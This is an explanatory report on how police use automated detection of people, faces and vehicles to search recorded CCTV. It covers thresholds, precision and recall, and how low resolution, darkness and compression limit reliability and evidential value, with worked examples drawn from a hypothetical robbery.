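# Automated detection of people, faces and vehicles in police CCTV: reliability on poor footage, use as evidence, and privacy

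## How police use software to search recorded video

Video analytics is software that finds and labels objects, people or events in video. Police forces use it mostly after a crime, on recordings from closed-circuit television (CCTV), doorbells, dashcams and phones, to find the few relevant minutes in footage that would take officers days or weeks to watch. Some tools search by clothing or vehicle. Others compare an unknown face with a database of photographs, read number plates, or flag events such as a fight. The results help direct investigations and are sometimes presented in court.

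One argument for such software is that people search video badly. *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (Idrees, Shah and Surette, 2018) reviewed research on people who watch surveillance video and described two ways they fail. When little changes on the screen for a long time, their attention drifts and they miss events in plain view. When they are looking for one particular thing, they miss other things, and the less an event resembles the target, the more likely they are to miss it. The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to forces in England and Wales, also warns that fast-forwarding skips frames.

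### From the recorder to the enquiry

Suppose a man robs a convenience store at 9.40 on a winter evening, and forty cameras cover the surrounding streets. When the time of an offence is known, the College advises taking about ten minutes of footage either side of it, which here would come to about 13 hours. But suspects sometimes visit a scene beforehand to plan, and a neighbour thinks she saw the man hanging about that morning, so the detectives take ten hours from every camera. One person watching the resulting 400 hours of video at normal speed would need ten working weeks.

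Police first have to retrieve the video, and quickly, because recorders overwrite their oldest footage. They collect it from recorders belonging to shops, a bus company and the council, and should produce a master copy, sealed or securely stored, that a court can later inspect. *Recovery and Acquisition of Video Evidence* (Cohen and MacLennan-Brown, 2022), a procedure written for British police, tells officers to begin by comparing the recorder's clock with a reliable one and noting the difference. If the clock runs four minutes slow, footage of a robber two streets away after the robbery could carry a time from before it. The procedure also tells officers to export the file in its native format, the one the recorder made it in, because that keeps the best picture, and filming the monitor with a phone is a last resort.

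Native files often play only in the manufacturer's own software, so the next step is to convert the various formats into video that the analytics software can read. Conversion can reduce picture quality and remove sound and metadata such as the time and date. For that reason, Cohen and MacLennan-Brown say altered copies should be marked "Converted Format". They also warn that some evidence-management systems process files automatically on upload or download without the operator seeing it, so an officer can unknowingly search a poorer copy.

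The analysis starts with detection. A frame of video is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its colour, and a detector is a model that marks where certain kinds of object appear in that grid. Given a frame of the street outside the shop, it might draw a box around a figure at the cash machine and label it "person". Developers train detectors on images that people have labelled, some containing the object and some not. Each box has a confidence score, which shows how strongly the model's calculation favours the label. The figure at the cash machine might score 0.91 and a dark shape in a doorway 0.38. A score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance of being right only if the scores match how often the model is right on similar footage.

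The detector processes each frame separately, so a person who takes 20 seconds to cross the view produces 600 boxes in video recorded at 30 frames a second. Tracking software then joins these boxes into a track, which is a record of one person or vehicle moving through the scene. Tracks break, or switch from one person to another, when people who look alike cross in front of each other.

Indexing makes the tracks searchable. Cumbria Constabulary, which uses software called BriefCam, has published a list of what its system records. For each person it stores an estimate of sex, whether the person is an adult or a child, the colour and length of upper and lower clothing, any hat, face covering or backpack, and whether they are carrying something. It also estimates height, speed and path across the screen. The force says the system does not record hair colour, skin colour or gait. Users can search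 for vehicles by colour and type. One search of 250 hours of footage produced more than 450,000 searchable objects, or about 1,800 per hour. At that rate the 400 hours from the robbery would yield about 720,000, though one person who walks past ten cameras would normally count at least ten times.

An index can also hold embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from images so that images of the same person or vehicle have similar lists. Two pictures of a robber from different cameras should give similar lists, and a picture of a passing postman should give quite a different one. An officer can then search with a picture instead of words like "blue top".

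An officer enters a description or an image, and the software returns a set of clips. A search for an adult male in a dark long-sleeved top with a backpack might reduce 720,000 objects to a few hundred. The search is fast because the software has already done the heavy computation. Idrees and colleagues hoped that software would also correct the second human failing, which is that viewers concentrating on one target miss other things. But a filter has the same problem because it returns only what matches the description. An accomplice waiting at the corner in a pale coat, without a bag, would not appear in the results unless someone also searched the 400 hours for a person like that.

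Reviewers should reduce those clips to a smaller number of confirmed sightings and record how they reached them. In Cumbria, the operator decides whether a clip shows the right person or vehicle. The College asks viewers to log which cameras they watched, for how long, what breaks they took and any reference image they used, and asks supervisors to check samples of the work. It also points out that defence solicitors can apply to see footage that the police never viewed. After a filtered search, the police will not have viewed most of the footage.

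Confirmed sightings may give officers the suspect's route, a camera with a better view of his face, a witness, or an object that he dropped. After a burglary in Barrow in April 2024, Cumbria's officers ran 36 hours of footage from 12 cameras through BriefCam and found the suspect in several places by his clothing. He had used a stolen bank card at a newsagent's, where CCTV showed him in a black fleece. The burglar had taken a black fleece with a rip near the armpit, and police recovered it when they arrested Gerard McBlain. The card and the torn fleece tied him to the crime, and he pleaded guilty to burglary and fraud.

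### Why a lower threshold finds more and errs more

Someone has to set the threshold, which is the score above which the software reports a detection or a match. With a threshold of 0.5, the software reports the figure at the cash machine (0.91) but not the shape in the doorway (0.38). If the shape was the robber standing in shadow, the search has missed him.

Two measures describe the effect of a threshold. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. If the robber appears in 40 of the indexed objects and the search returns 30 of them, recall is 75 per cent. Precision is the share of reported results that are correct. If the search returns 40 results in total and only those 30 are correct, precision is also 75 per cent.

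Lowering the threshold raises recall because some genuine sightings score poorly. A man who is far off, half hidden behind a van or badly lit may score less than a stranger in a similar jacket under a street lamp. Any threshold low enough to admit the poor views of the robber therefore also admits good views of other people. If a lower setting finds 38 of the robber's 40 appearances but also reports one in a thousand of the roughly 720,000 other objects, it produces about 720 false results. Recall rises to 95 per cent, but precision falls to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, and it gets worse as the archive grows while the number of real sightings stays the same.

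The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the same trade-off for face matching and leaves the police to decide the balance according to the circumstances. The right setting depends on the job. A team looking for a missing child may accept hundreds of false clips to avoid losing one true one, whereas an officer with only an hour may not reach the end of such a list and so may miss the extra true clips it contains.

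A threshold also applies only to its own stage. If the detector finds 90 per cent of the robber's appearances, the index labels his clothing correctly in 90 per cent of those, and the reviewer recognises him in 90 per cent of the remaining clips, the whole search finds about 73 per cent of his appearances (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming that the errors are independent. Later stages cannot recover a person the detector missed, so an empty result is weak evidence that somebody was not there.

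### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Face search" and "AI video analysis" can refer to quite different operations, and the consequences of a mistake depend on the operation.

Face detection software finds faces in video without identifying whose they are. If a camera on a bus recorded a robber's face, for example, the software would draw a box around it. A false detection wastes a moment of the reviewer's time, and a missed face may cause the reviewer to overlook a usable picture.

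Finding the man again on the other 39 cameras is called re-identification, which means matching a person across footage by overall appearance, without identifying them by name. It usually relies on clothing and build, but many people look similar in both, and anyone can change clothes. A false match adds a sighting of someone else to the robber's supposed route.

Police use retrospective facial recognition to identify an unknown person. The software compares a still of the person's face with a database of known faces, which in England and Wales is normally the custody photographs on the Police National Database. It returns a list of the most similar images, a trained operator decides whether any of them is a match, and an investigating officer then makes further checks. A mistake here can be much more serious, because police may identify someone who was nowhere near the scene. The accuracy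 of these searches depends heavily on the quality of the still.

Interpreting an event is a different problem, because the software must classify what people are doing. Idrees and colleagues give the example of an assault and a vigorous friendly hug. A person can tell them apart at once, but software has to learn the difference from examples, which are scarce because serious crimes are rare on any one camera.

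The law may come to depend on such distinctions. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) separated biometric technologies such as face matching from "inferential" ones, which draw conclusions from the body and its movements, and from object recognition, which matches things like hats, bags and vehicles. It asked whether new legislation should cover all three. Its example of object recognition was searching hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV to trace the route of a violent suspect in a particular jacket. "Object recognition" is a slightly odd label for this example, since the search is for a person.

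Live facial recognition, the use that gets most public attention, starts with a watchlist of people the police want to find. They put a camera on a van or lamppost, and the software compares each passing face with the list within moments. If there is no match, the system deletes the image immediately. In a retrospective search, as in the robbery investigation, police start with one unidentified face and have time to check the result. They choose where to put a live camera, but in a retrospective search they have to use whatever picture a shop's camera happened to take. Accuracy figures from live cameras are therefore a poor guide to how well the software works on a blurred still from a recording.

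Retrospective searching is far more widespread than the use of live cameras. Every force in England and Wales does it, and the Home Office counts more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. In the consultation, the Home Office said that ten forces had used live cameras, but in the guide it published the same day, it said 13 or more.

### Who uses these tools

In 2018 Idrees and colleagues found that police made little use of computer vision beyond face recognition and number plate readers, although products for searching whole archives already existed. In the mid-2010s UKAuthority reported on SeeQuestor, which combined software with powerful hardware and which the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police had helped to test on past cases. The system converted thousands of hours of video to a single format, filtered out stretches without motion, detected people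 and faces, and searched by attribute.

BriefCam offers a similar range. Besides Cumbria, West Midlands Police use it, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. The company began in Israel and now belongs to the Danish firm Milestone Systems. A newer product, S21 CCTV, runs offline on a force's own equipment. Forensic Focus' *CCTV Review Under Pressure* (2026), a text from its maker, Semantics 21, describes it as a tool for face and vehicle search, plate reading, synchronising several cameras and redaction. Forensic Focus' *Semantics 21’s CCTV Review Tool Is Built For Footage That Cannot Wait* (2026), also from the company, adds enhancement and reporting. Sales material like this is a fair guide to what a force can buy, but it doesn't show how often the results are right.

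The British government wants police to use this kind of software much more widely. In June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years. Its announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, cited a kidnapping case in which police got through 800 hours of footage in three hours. Up to ten forces are to pilot tools for sorting and summarising digital evidence during 2026–27, and all forces are to follow in 2027. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) lists CCTV analysis among the centre's first-year priorities. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes American police departments also turning to AI to analyse evidence and to manage data from body cameras and surveillance systems.

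It is harder to establish how many forces search recorded video this way and which products they use. PoliceAI promised a public register of the AI tools that police use, with a first version by autumn 2026. Researchers at Northumbria University have built their own map of police systems. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026), they say the field is more complex and faster-moving than most people inside the system realise.

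## What poor resolution, darkness and compression remove from footage

Search software can only use the detail left in the footage. In the convenience store robbery, a person standing where the camera hangs might have seen the man's face clearly, but the recording shows a grey smudge. The sensor never captured some of the detail, the recorder discarded more to save disk space, and the police may have lost a little when they converted the file.

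### Too few pixels

Each pixel averages the light from one small patch of the scene, so any detail smaller than the patch disappears. The size of the patch depends on the camera's resolution and on how wide a view it covers:

pixels per metre = image width in pixels / width of the scene in metres

How much detail a camera records of a person depends on the width of the scene at the distance where the person is standing. Suppose a high-definition camera opposite the shop records 1,920 pixels across 16 metres of pavement. That gives 120 pixels per metre, so each pixel covers about 8 millimetres. If the robber faces the camera and his eyes are 63 millimetres apart, they are 7.6 pixels apart in the image. His whole face, about 16 centimetres wide, takes up 19 pixels. When he is twice as far from the camera, the same 1,920 pixels cover 32 metres and his eyes are less than 4 pixels apart. A wide-angle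 lens lets one camera cover more of the street, but with fewer pixels per metre.

The angle of view can remove more detail. If the robber turns his head 45 degrees to one side, the 7.6 pixels between his eyes shrink to about 5.3. Henderson, Blasi and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the impurity of street-scene video footage* that CCTV cameras often sit very high and cover a long view, in which distant objects lose colour and texture. A camera looking steeply down may record only hair or the peak of a cap, and a higher resolution would not reveal the face.

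Installers can plan their cameras with IEC 62676-4, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission that links pixel densities to what a viewer can do with the picture. The 2014 edition, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*, had categories that included detecting, observing, recognising and identifying a person. *Understanding OODPCVS, the new image detail classification framework in IEC 62676-4:2025*, by the camera maker Hikvision, gives the densities for these four as 25, 62, 125 and 250 pixels per metre. The current edition, which has the same title, replaced the old categories with seven levels in October 2025. The descriptions below follow *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera maker Axis. The last two columns apply the formula to eyes 63 millimetres apart and an image 1,920 pixels wide.

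| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can do | Pixels between the eyes | Widest scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Tell whether something is moving | 1.3 | 96 m |
| Outline | 40 | Make out an object and its direction | 2.5 | 48 m |
| Discern | 80 | Tell people, vehicles and animals apart | 5 | 24 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Follow movements, without personal characteristics | 8 | 15.4 m |
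| Characterise | 250 | Describe a type of person, their gait and behaviour | 16 | 7.7 m |
| Validate | 500 | Confirm a known person | 32 | 3.8 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | Establish identity with high certainty | 95 | 1.3 m |

The camera opposite the shop records 120 pixels per metre, just short of 125. Under the old scheme, 125 was enough for recognition, which Hikvision explains as being able to tell that someone is the same person seen earlier. Under the new scheme, according to Axis, a viewer at 125 cannot tell a man from a woman. The old threshold for identification, 250, is now enough only for a general description. To reach 1,500, the camera would have to cover a strip of pavement 1.3 metres wide, about the width of a doorway.

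Michael Meissner, who led the revision, explained the change in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025). The old figure came from analogue television and was based on the assumption that a viewer could identify anyone whose body filled the height of the screen. It did not account for low light, noise or compression. The 2014 edition had also stated that identification would be possible "beyond reasonable doubt". Meissner reports that forensic experts consider this impossible, but that goes too far because he takes the phrase to mean complete certainty, and courts do not.

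The levels are a less certain guide for software. Meissner says 500 pixels per metre is enough for most automatic face recognition, but Axis says the levels apply only when people interpret the images. Axis also warns that a camera can meet the figure and still fail because of the light, the lens or the compression.

### Darkness, glare and movement

Light arrives as particles called photons, and the number that lands on a pixel varies at random by about its own square root. A count of 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1 per cent, while a count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. At night the camera amplifies the weak signal to make the picture visible, and the amplified variation appears as grain, or noise. If a jacket is 5 per cent darker than the wall behind it, the difference is clear by day but can disappear in the grain at night. *Image usefulness of compressed surveillance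 footage with different scene contents* (Tsifouti, 2016) reports that footage from a London bus was noisier when shot at night under the bus's own lights than when shot in daylight.

In the dark, a camera can gather more light by opening the lens wider, which narrows the range of distances in focus, or by exposing each frame for longer, which blurs anything that moves. A man who walks across the view at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 centimetres during an exposure of a twenty-fifth of a second. At 120 pixels per metre, that smears every point on his face across almost 7 pixels, nearly the distance between his eyes. If he runs at 4 metres per second, the smear is as wide as his face. Parked cars and shopfronts stay sharp, so the frame can look clear overall even though his face is blurred.

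When headlamp glare pushes a pixel to its maximum value, the camera records plain white, whatever was there. Automatic exposure may then darken the whole picture, making people beside the car harder to distinguish from noise. Strong sunlight can have a similar effect. In some of Tsifouti's bus scenes, about half of the face measured around 97 on a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), while the other half measured about 50. Henderson and colleagues add to these causes fires and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, which are common in the footage police most want to examine. Rain and snow look like noise and, when heavy, can hide people altogether.

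Many cameras switch to infrared after dark and illuminate the scene with light that people cannot see. The picture is brighter but has no true colour. Its greys show how strongly each material reflects infrared, and some black fabrics reflect it well and come out pale. A search for a robber in a dark top could miss him if the top looks light grey in the footage.

Recorders often keep only some of the frames. European television uses 25 frames a second, but Tsifouti says security systems commonly record at five or fewer to save storage. If a suspect looks towards the camera for three of the 25 frames in a second, a recorder that keeps one frame a second has a 12 per cent chance of keeping one of the three. At that rate, a man walking past the shop would also move 168 pixels between frames, which makes it harder for tracking software to join the detections. The 2025 edition of the standard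 adds tables of the number of frames needed at different speeds.

Older analogue systems use interlacing, which captures the odd and even lines of the picture at slightly different moments. When a recorder merges both sets of lines into one frame, moving people have jagged, comb-like edges. Removing one set fixes this but halves the vertical detail.

### How compression discards detail

Uncompressed high-definition video at 25 frames a second takes up about 560 gigabytes an hour. A recorder set to 4 megabits per second stores 1.8 gigabytes an hour, roughly one three-hundredth as much. Much of that saving is harmless because most of a street does not change from one frame to the next, but some of it comes from discarding detail.

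Tsifouti studied H.264, a compression standard widely used in CCTV. The encoder, which compresses the video, divides each frame into small blocks. For each block, it searches nearby frames for a similar patch and stores an instruction to copy it, with a shift if the patch has moved. Unchanging areas, such as empty pavement, therefore take almost no data to store.

The copied patch rarely matches the real block exactly, so the encoder also stores the difference between them. It describes that difference as a sum of standard patterns, which range from a flat tone through broad stripes to fine checks, with a number for the strength of each. It then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 20, a strength of 184 is stored as 9 and played back as 180. A strength of 9 is stored as 0, so that pattern disappears from the picture. A larger step saves more space but removes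 more patterns.

Compression removes the most detail from a small, dark, moving figure. A black cap differs only slightly in brightness from dark hair, so the patterns that describe the edge between them are weak and easily round to zero. On a small figure, important features are also only a pixel or two wide, and losing the fine patterns can remove them completely. On a large, close face, the same features spread over many pixels, and some of the broader patterns that describe them survive. Movement makes the loss worse because a swinging arm or a creasing jacket no longer matches any patch in another frame, so more of the figure's image depends on the rounded differences.

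How much detail compression leaves in a face also depends on the rest of the frame. Some recorders hold the data rate constant, so when a bus drives past and many blocks need new data at once, the encoder increases the step size, which makes the robber's face coarser. Grain has a similar effect because random noise never matches the previous frame, so the encoder uses data on it that could have gone to the face.

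Encoders usually store colour more coarsely than brightness because human eyes are less sensitive to colour detail. They commonly keep one colour sample for each two-by-two block of pixels. The camera opposite the shop then has 60 colour samples per metre, so a thin red stripe on a sleeve may blend into the fabric around it.

### What compression did to three police tasks

Tsifouti, who worked at the Home Office's science centre, tested how H.264 compression affects face recognition by people, face recognition by software and automated detection of intruders.

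For the human test, she put about ten camcorders on a London bus, in positions Transport for London recommends, and filmed 26 actors as passengers in sunshine and at night. She chose 25 scenes from this footage and grouped them by the lightness of the face, its distance and angle, and how busy the picture was. Close faces had about 44 pixels between the eyes and distant ones about 25. She compressed each scene to between 9 and 12 data rates, from 300 to 2,800 kilobits per second. Police officers, surveillance officers and bus analysts then judged whether each compressed version was as useful as the original for facial information. The six scenes that compression harmed most also went through five recording systems common on London buses, and the experts judged those versions too.

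The automated face test used the same material and three basic recognition methods to measure how much compression changed the software's representation of each face. For the intruder test, Tsifouti ran four detection systems on footage of a fenced strip of grass, which she compressed at both 5 and 25 frames a second. The footage showed 110 intrusions by people walking or running. Other footage contained only distractions such as foxes, birds and snow.

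People were more sensitive to compression than the automated systems were. The human experts found that compression degraded dark faces most and normally lit faces least. The face recognition software was most affected on faces that were partly bright and partly in shadow, and least affected on dark faces, probably because an underexposed face has little detail for compression to change. The software may still have failed to recognise dark faces. In the intruder test, compression often affected scenes with people who ran or were close to the camera. The runners fit the explanation above, but the close intruders do not, since they appear larger. Perhaps they crossed the view faster and changed more between frames.

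These results are a better guide to recorder settings than to the accuracy of a modern search. The experts judged whether a picture was still useful, but did not have to identify anyone. The camcorders were sharper than a typical bus camera, and the three face recognition methods were simple even for 2016. Light compression may not make software less accurate. In an earlier test that Tsifouti reviewed, some face recognition systems did better on moderately compressed photographs than on the originals, possibly because compression smooths out noise. Transport for London applied her recommended compression settings on one of its buses.

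### Files that police cannot open

Henderson and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London had a more basic problem with the 3.07 terabytes of video the Metropolitan Police gave them from criminal investigations. Only 929 gigabytes, about 30 per cent, was in non-proprietary formats. The rest needed software from the recorder's manufacturer, and the sample involved eleven different players. These figures come from one force a decade ago, so they may well have changed.

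Manufacturers had practical reasons for using their own formats. CCTV recorders have weak processors and must show live pictures with little delay, and manufacturers often want to combine footage from several cameras and a time stamp in one stream. But many supposedly standard files did not follow the standard either. In ordinary players, some appeared upside down, stretched or black for long periods, and others lost half the picture.

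One video had the wrong proportions before the recorder encoded it, and the file didn't contain the correct ones. Another lacked data that a standard player needs, so it played with visible faults. Other files were intact but opened only in the right player, and an officer without that player could easily take them for corrupt.

When police could not convert a file, they played it on a computer and recorded the screen. This was slow, added a lot of noise and lost the original frame rate. If the original had five frames a second and the screen recording had 25, every frame appeared five times, so a walking man stood still for four frames and then jumped. A viewer would not notice, but software that measures movement between frames would produce misleading results.

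### Why the losses combine

These problems make one another worse. On the camera opposite the shop, the robber's eyes are only 7.6 pixels apart, even before darkness and compression degrade the image. A long exposure reduces the grain but blurs his face by almost 7 pixels as he walks. A short exposure avoids the blur but leaves more grain, which uses up data and forces the encoder to round more coarsely. A low frame rate also makes it less likely that the recorder caught him standing still under a lamp.

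Some footage contains more information than is visible at first. An officer can brighten a dark face if the recorder stored differences in brightness within the shadows, and can stretch a squashed picture back into shape. Several frames of the same face may each contain slightly different detail. Knowing the recorder's settings and the light and weather at the time helps, but analysts often lack that information, according to the College of Policing's *Towards the optimised field retrieval of audio-visual (AV) surveillance media*, a page about a research project on collecting CCTV.

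Software cannot recover detail that the recording does not contain. If compression rounds strengths to the nearest multiple of 20, then 9, 3 and −6 all become 0, and no later calculation can recover the original value. A pixel that averages a scar with the skin around it can have the same value as one that covers slightly darker skin, so two different men can produce identical pixels. Reconstruction software can draw a convincing face from those pixels, but it fills in the missing detail from what it learned from other faces. To learn more about the man in the footage, police need another recording of him, or the original file if they have been working from a poorer copy.

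## Detecting people and vehicles in a frame

If the detector misses a person or vehicle, no later stage can recover it. The detector works on a picture that the camera and recorder have already degraded, and it usually starts by discarding most of the remaining pixels.

### From pixels to boxes

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which the paper calls the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. Other detectors differ in detail, but most follow similar steps.

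The software first resizes the frame. YOLO26 normally works on an image 640 pixels across. A 1,920 by 1,080 frame from the camera opposite the shop shrinks to 640 by 360 pixels, so each new pixel replaces nine old ones.

A neural network then extracts features. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value where the pixels match a simple pattern, such as a dark edge beside a light one. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, such as a shoulder or a wheel. Training adjusts the filters until the network's boxes agree with the ones people drew, so nobody has to design the patterns by hand.

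The features form three grids, whose square cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells, or 8,400 in all. For each cell, the network predicts the four sides of a box and a score for each kind of object, such as "person" or "car". Almost all of these boxes score close to zero and fall below the threshold.

Several cells usually cover the robber, and each may propose its own box. The traditional remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest. If an accomplice stands half behind the robber, their boxes may overlap so much that the software deletes one man's box as a duplicate. YOLO26 can skip this step because its developers also trained it to give a single box per object. In that mode it is slightly less accurate and returns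 at most 300 boxes per frame, which may be too few for a football crowd.

### How researchers score a detector

To decide whether a box is correct, researchers compare it with one that a person drew. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is 0.5 or more. Suppose the robber's true box in the shrunken frame is 20 pixels wide and 70 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size two pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 18 × 70 = 1,260 pixels and together cover 1,540, so the IoU is 0.82. For a distant man 5 pixels wide and 18 tall, the same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 54 / 126 = 0.43, which counts as a miss. An officer looking at that box would still have found him, so these scores can slightly understate how well a detector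 finds small targets.

Average precision (AP) measures how well the scores separate correct boxes from wrong ones. Suppose four people appear in a test clip and the detector returns five boxes, ranked here by score.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
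| 0.40 | No | 60% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If a frame contains four people, each one the detector finds adds a quarter to recall, at the precision it has reached by then. If it finds three of them, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, and misses the fourth, AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, which researchers often write as 69.

The largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. This score averages AP over 80 kinds of object and a range of IoU thresholds, so it is not the percentage of people the model finds.

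A detector can also have a high average recall and still miss almost everyone in one kind of footage. If a test contains 900 people in daylight and 100 at night, a detector that finds 95 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second has an overall recall of 86 per cent. The footage from the robbery was recorded at night, so the 5 per cent figure would be the relevant one.

AP also covers every possible threshold, whereas a police search uses one. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, with nearly 195,000 labelled pedestrians. ALFNet missed 7 per cent of the pedestrians with no threshold, 44 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 61 per cent at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN missed 1, 8 and 11 per cent at the same settings. An officer who knows only the threshold therefore knows little about how many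 people the search will miss.

### Why small figures and faces disappear

In footage from the camera opposite the shop, a man 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide is 210 pixels tall and 60 wide. Shrinking the frame reduces him to 70 by 20. At four times the distance, he is about 18 pixels tall and 5 wide in the shrunken frame, which is narrower than one cell of YOLO26's finest grid.

Such figures also cause a problem in training. The training software normally matches each labelled object with the cells whose centres lie inside its box, so the network learns nothing from a tiny box that contains no centre. Jocher and colleagues fixed this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when choosing the cells. In their test on COCO, AP for small objects rose from 29.0 to 29.6, still far below the 63.8 for large ones.

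*When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) reports that detectors tested on VisDrone, a benchmark of scenes filmed from drones, found almost nothing smaller than about 6 pixels in the resized image. Using a larger input image helps recall as much as cutting the frame into tiles and searching each one at full resolution, because recall depends on the object's size when it reaches the network.

However, tiling multiplies the computing work. At 25 frames a second, the 400 hours of footage from the robbery contain 36 million frames. Jocher and colleagues report that their largest model takes 11.8 milliseconds per image on one common graphics processor, so the search would take about 118 hours. Cutting each frame into six tiles would raise that to almost 30 days. Using more processors or skipping frames would shorten the search, but a supplier who advertises fast searches has a reason to shrink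 each frame instead of tiling it.

Low resolution is only part of the reason detectors miss small objects. Halving the resolution of large objects lowered recall by only 0.03. Recall was 0.09 lower for objects that were small to begin with than for these reduced objects at the same apparent size. Small objects in these scenes are often in crowds or partly behind something else.

Scores on ordinary photographs are a poor guide to performance on such scenes. In *Reading Decoder Trajectories* (2026), the RT-DETR detector scored 53 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, but 15 on VisDrone, a set of drone images, and only 6 on VisDrone's small objects. Specialised models do much better on VisDrone. The best one in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) scored 40.6 overall, though it still scored much lower on small objects (33.1) than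 on large ones (63.1).

Faces are smaller still, and a face search can start only after the software has detected a face. When the software resizes the frame, the robber's face shrinks from 19 pixels wide to about 6. One remedy is to look for the face in the original frame, inside the box around the person. But if the person detector misses a man, the software never runs a face search on him, even if his face would have been good enough.

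### What compression does to detection

Early tests suggested that the camera could affect detection more than compression did. In 2013, Kafetzakis, Xilouris and colleagues recompressed two-minute clips from three CCTV cameras and ran an older, hand-designed type of person detector on them (*The Impact of Video Transcoding Parameters on Event Detection for Surveillance Systems*). They counted a person as found if the detector marked them in more than half the frames along their path. On one camera, recall was 83 per cent in the original footage and 81 per cent at the lowest data rate, 128 kilobits per second. On another, it fell from 33 per cent to 25 per cent.

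*Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (Aqqa, Mantini and Shah, 2019) tested four neural-network detectors on thirty surveillance videos compressed to 12 levels. Average precision (AP) fell by at least 17 per cent even at the lightest level, and by 55 to 78 per cent at the heaviest. The detectors mainly failed by missing objects. The detector that performed best under compression had an AP of 0.44 at the heaviest level, and removing all its false detections would have raised that only to 0.51.

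Compression reduced detection accuracy most for small objects. Between the lightest and heaviest compression, average precision fell from 0.98 to 0.90 for people who appeared largest in the frame, from 0.85 to 0.50 for those who appeared smallest, and from 0.59 to 0.11 for the smallest backpacks. A search for a robber's backpack could therefore fail even where the detector finds the robber. Aqqa and colleagues used each detector's own results on the uncompressed video as the correct answers, so these figures leave out anyone the detector missed in that video.

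In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) found much less harm from moderate compression. They collected 50 surveillance videos, including CCTV, dashcam and body-worn footage, and labelled people, bikes and vehicles in 5,790 frames. They compressed each video to five levels and ran a version of YOLOv5 that they had trained partly on surveillance-style footage. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum).

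| Compression setting | Average data rate (Mb/s) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (lightest) | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 (heaviest) | 0.12 | 0.76 |

A recorder could therefore store about a seventh of the data with almost no loss in detection. With heavier compression, results differed greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. At the heaviest setting, detection still worked reasonably well in some videos but failed in dark or unevenly lit scenes, and it was also worse for fast-moving objects. It was worst for bikes, perhaps because compression easily erases their thin frames from the image.

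The two studies used different measures and detectors, so their results are hard to reconcile exactly. The surveillance footage in O'Byrne and colleagues' training set may explain part of the difference.

They then retrained the detector with 22,571 extra images that imitated compressed CCTV. F1 on the most compressed footage rose by only about 1 per cent, though more or better training images might help further. The original model also could not reliably detect a person when the CCTV recorder's timestamp was printed over them. To address this, the researchers added random dates and addresses to the extra images.

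### Darkness, infrared and fog

On real streets, detectors miss people about twice as often at night as by day. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on images from vehicle cameras, counting only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. On average, the detectors missed 19 per cent of adults by day and 38 per cent at night. The choice of detector mattered more than the time of day. At night, four general-purpose detectors missed between 7 and 19 per cent of adults, while four designed for pedestrians missed between 50 and 73 per cent.

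Detectors can perform far worse in poor light. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) trained three detectors on daylight images from search-and-rescue drones. The detectors found 75 to 89 per cent of people in clear test images. The researchers then darkened the images and added realistic noise. With a third of the original light, the share of people found ranged from zero to 45 per cent. With 4.5 per cent of the light, about the level of a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody.

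One of the detectors also failed on 300 real night photographs taken by drones over cities, finding 2 of the 759 people in them. The unfamiliar streets probably contributed as well as the darkness, because the detector had been trained on daytime rescue scenes. Retraining on moderately dark images raised recall on the most heavily artificially darkened images from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent, but the retrained detector still found only 4 people in the real photographs. A supplier's results on artificially darkened footage may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a real street.

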